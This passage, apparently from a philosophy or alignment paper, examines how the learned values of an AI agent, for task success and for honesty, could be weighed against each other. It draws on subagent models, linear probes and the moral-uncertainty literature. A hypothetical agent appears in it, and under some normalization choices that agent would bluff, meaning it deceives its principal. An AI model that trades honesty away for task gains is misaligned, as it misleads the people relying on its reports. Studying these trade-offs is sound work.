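Lee and colleagues, whose model equates utility with log-probability, do give each component its own unit. They still need weights to add the components, and they take these as given. In their motivating example, each part of an n-part network has a weight of 1/n.

Their own theorems show that the network's output reveals little about the weights. Suppose a network favors one outcome over another with odds of 4 to 1. If it has two equally weighted subagents, its odds are the geometric mean of theirs. The subagents could agree, with odds of 8 to 1 and 2 to 1, or conflict sharply, with odds of 64 to 1 and 1 to 4. Lee and colleagues prove that for any number of subagents and any fixed weights, as long as at least two are positive, there are distinct subagents that combine to produce the same output. For nearly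 any weights, this remains true if some of the subagents are known in advance and at least two others are free to vary. So even if researchers had correctly identified an honesty subagent and a task subagent, the output at a single step wouldn't determine how much each one counts unless they also knew what else the network contained.

### What interpretability can measure

A network's internal activations might provide information about its values that its behavior does not. Mazeika and colleagues trained *linear probes*, which compute a weighted sum of these activations, to predict the utility of an outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. This suggests that these models represent an outcome's utility in a fairly simple form.

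The probes don't provide an independent unit, because the researchers trained them on the model's choices, so their outputs are on the same scale as the fitted utilities. They also predict the utility of the whole outcome, not separate scores for task and honesty. A probe can also detect information that is present in the network but doesn't affect its choice.

Even if researchers found one direction in the activations that tracked honesty and another that tracked the task, the size of an activation wouldn't measure how much the value counts. In a simple network, an honesty activation that runs from 0 to 1 and feeds into the choice with a strength of 10 has the same effect as one that runs from 0 to 10 and feeds in with a strength of 1. Scale and weight are interchangeable here, just as they are in the sum of two utility functions. Normalizing the activations to equal variance could make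 these two networks behave differently or alike, depending on whether it also adjusted the connections to compensate, so the choice of what to normalize would again be arbitrary.

Researchers could measure the effect on the choice. They could increase the honesty activation by a small amount, see how far the odds of telling all rise, and find the change in the task activation that cancels the rise. The two changes would give an exchange rate. If it matched the rate inferred from the agent's trade-offs, that would be good evidence that the agent contains two values that it adds. If the effect of the honesty activation changed with the context or with the level of the task activation, that would be evidence against a fixed sum. In either case, researchers would have measured r directly and would not need a rule to set the scales.

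### How many values are there?

Equal say gives equal influence to values with equal weight, so its results depend on how we count the values. Suppose we discover that the agent's honesty is two values with identical scores. Under equal variance, each counts for 14.8 units of task, or 29.6 together. The agent then tells all instead of disclosing part of the truth, even though its scores for the options haven't changed.

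Values that differ slightly cause the same trouble. We could describe the honesty value as two rules, one against deceiving people and one in favor of volunteering the facts. Let options *a*, *b* and *e* score 1 on not deceiving, let *a* and *e* score 1 on volunteering, and let all other scores be 0. The average of these two columns is exactly the original honesty column. But each has a standard deviation of 0.49, and normalizing them separately makes the original unit of honesty worth 27.0 units of task. The task value can also be divided, into finishing on time, keeping to the budget and so on:

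| Values counted, with equal variance | r | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| One task value, one honesty value | 14.8 | *b*: disclose part |
| Honesty counted twice | 29.6 | *a*: tell all |
| Task counted twice | 7.4 | *b*: disclose part |
| Task counted four times | 3.7 | *c*: bluff |
| Honesty as two rules | 27.0 | *a*: tell all |
| Honesty as two rules, each with half the weight | 13.5 | *b*: disclose part |

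Dividing the weight among the parts, as in the last row, removes most of the problem. In the model of Lee and colleagues it removes all of it, because they prove that replacing a subagent with several smaller ones changes nothing if the parts together reproduce the original and their weights add up to its weight. Equal variance doesn't quite have this property because it rescales each part separately, so r is 13.5 in the last row instead of 14.8.

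Someone who is uncertain about morality can naturally weight moral theories by her credence in them. If she distinguishes two versions of utilitarianism, she splits her credence in utilitarianism between them, and the total stays the same. Learned values have no such total to split. To give the two honesty rules half the weight each, we must already think that honesty as a whole deserves the same weight as the task, which is the question the normalization rule was meant to answer. We can't settle this from the network's output either, because the same output is compatible with any number of subagents.

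An agent's exchange rate doesn't depend on how many values we count. If r is 8.5 and we redescribe honesty as two rules, each rule is worth 4.25 units of task, and the agent's choices stay the same.

### Is a value owed fairness?

A person whose preferences never affect the outcome has a complaint. Andrew Sepielli objects, however, that nobody wrongs a theory by letting it lose, and this seems to apply at least as strongly to a learned tendency. If training has left an agent with a slight liking for short messages, the agent does not seem to owe that liking anything.

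A defender could say, along the lines of Richard Ngo's theory, that some values belong to subagents with interests, so there is someone to treat fairly. But equal influence would have no definite meaning until we knew which subagents have interests and how many there are. And subagents that could negotiate might well agree on something other than equal variance.

A person can also want balance for herself. Someone who cares about both her work and her family may be uneasy if she always chooses work, even if each decision looks right by her current exchange rate. Her wish for balance is a further preference, with its own strength, and can be added to the sum like any other. It gives her no reason to make the two variances exactly equal.

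Equal say would transfer more easily if the learned values were competing hypotheses about what the designers intended. For example, designers might have meant to give an agent one goal but be unsure whether the task value or the honesty value captures it. They could then assign a credence to each value. The arguments from neutrality and voting power would apply much as they do to moral theories, and splitting a hypothesis would divide its credence between the parts. But most designers want an agent to be both helpful and honest. They are unsure how much each value should count, which is uncertainty about r.

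### Comparison by deliberation

Two proposals from the literature on moral uncertainty approach comparisons between theories without a statistical rule. The philosopher Stefan Riedener defends a *constructivist* account, on which these comparisons are the result of ideal deliberation, guided by certain epistemic norms, about what a person ought to do given her uncertainty. They are not facts that hold independently of the people who are uncertain. One advantage of this account, according to Riedener, is that it needs fewer metaphysical assumptions than some of its rivals.

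On this view, the agent in the example would deliberate about what to do without first finding r, and r would be whatever rate fits its conclusions. If it concluded that partial disclosure was right, r would lie between 4 and 16 because of that judgment. Two agents with the same columns could have different rates without either being mistaken. Equal variance could be at most one consideration in the deliberation. An agent too simple to deliberate might have no rate in this sense, even if its behavior fitted one perfectly.

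Whether this helps depends on what the agent deliberates with. A person can step back from her attachment to a theory and ask what follows from her uncertainty. If an agent deliberates using only the values and strengths that training gave it, it may just arrive at its existing exchange rate. Requiring deliberation to be ideal is supposed to rule out some of these results, but we would need a detailed account of the norms to say which.

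Jennifer Rose Carr proposed in 2020 that a person should spread her credence over hypotheses about how valuable her options are, instead of over moral theories. If all the hypotheses use the same unit, she can maximize expected value without comparing the theories.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that this doesn't solve the hard part, which is finding a reason to think that the hypotheses share a unit. In one of Aboodi's examples, a man is unsure whether eating fish is permissible. He finds a blog post in which Peter Singer recommends maximizing one function, and an old manuscript in which W. D. Ross recommends maximizing another. He is now thinking only about two functions that assign values to his options, not about theories. But nothing suggests that the functions use the same unit, so he can't justify averaging them until he finds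 an exchange rate.

Aboodi's other example shows how the proposal can work. A woman named Inti is deciding whether to eat a fish, and she has conflicting intuitions about whether animal suffering matters much compared with human concerns. If it doesn't, she values eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1, with 0 for a neutral act. If it matters as much as human suffering, she values eating at −6 in the same unit. Avoiding the fish stays at −1, because she has good reason to think that the frustration of missing the meal is equally bad on both assumptions. With a credence of one half in each, eating has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2.5 and avoiding has an expected value of −1, so she should avoid the fish.

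Because Inti has a reason for holding the frustration fixed, she also avoids the two-envelopes problem, which arises when an agent has no reason to hold one unit fixed instead of another. Normalizing would discard what she knows about the relative sizes of the gaps. With only two options, equal range and equal variance would both make the gap of 2 in favor of eating as large as the gap of 5 in favor of avoiding, leaving her with a tie. Aboodi adds that the comparison is still justified if Inti thinks of her two hypotheses as theories, because she built both of them herself, in one unit.

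A designer who writes the task and honesty columns together can do the same. Suppose she decides while writing them that the gap between telling all and bluffing is equally likely to be worth 5 or 15 units of task. If she has reason to hold the task unit fixed, the expected rate is 10 and the agent should disclose part of the truth. An agent that can weigh both of its values in one deliberation may also be in Inti's position. Two components trained on separate rewards are more like the blog post and the manuscript. Each gives a value to every option, but neither contains the information the designer would need to convert one component's values into the other's.
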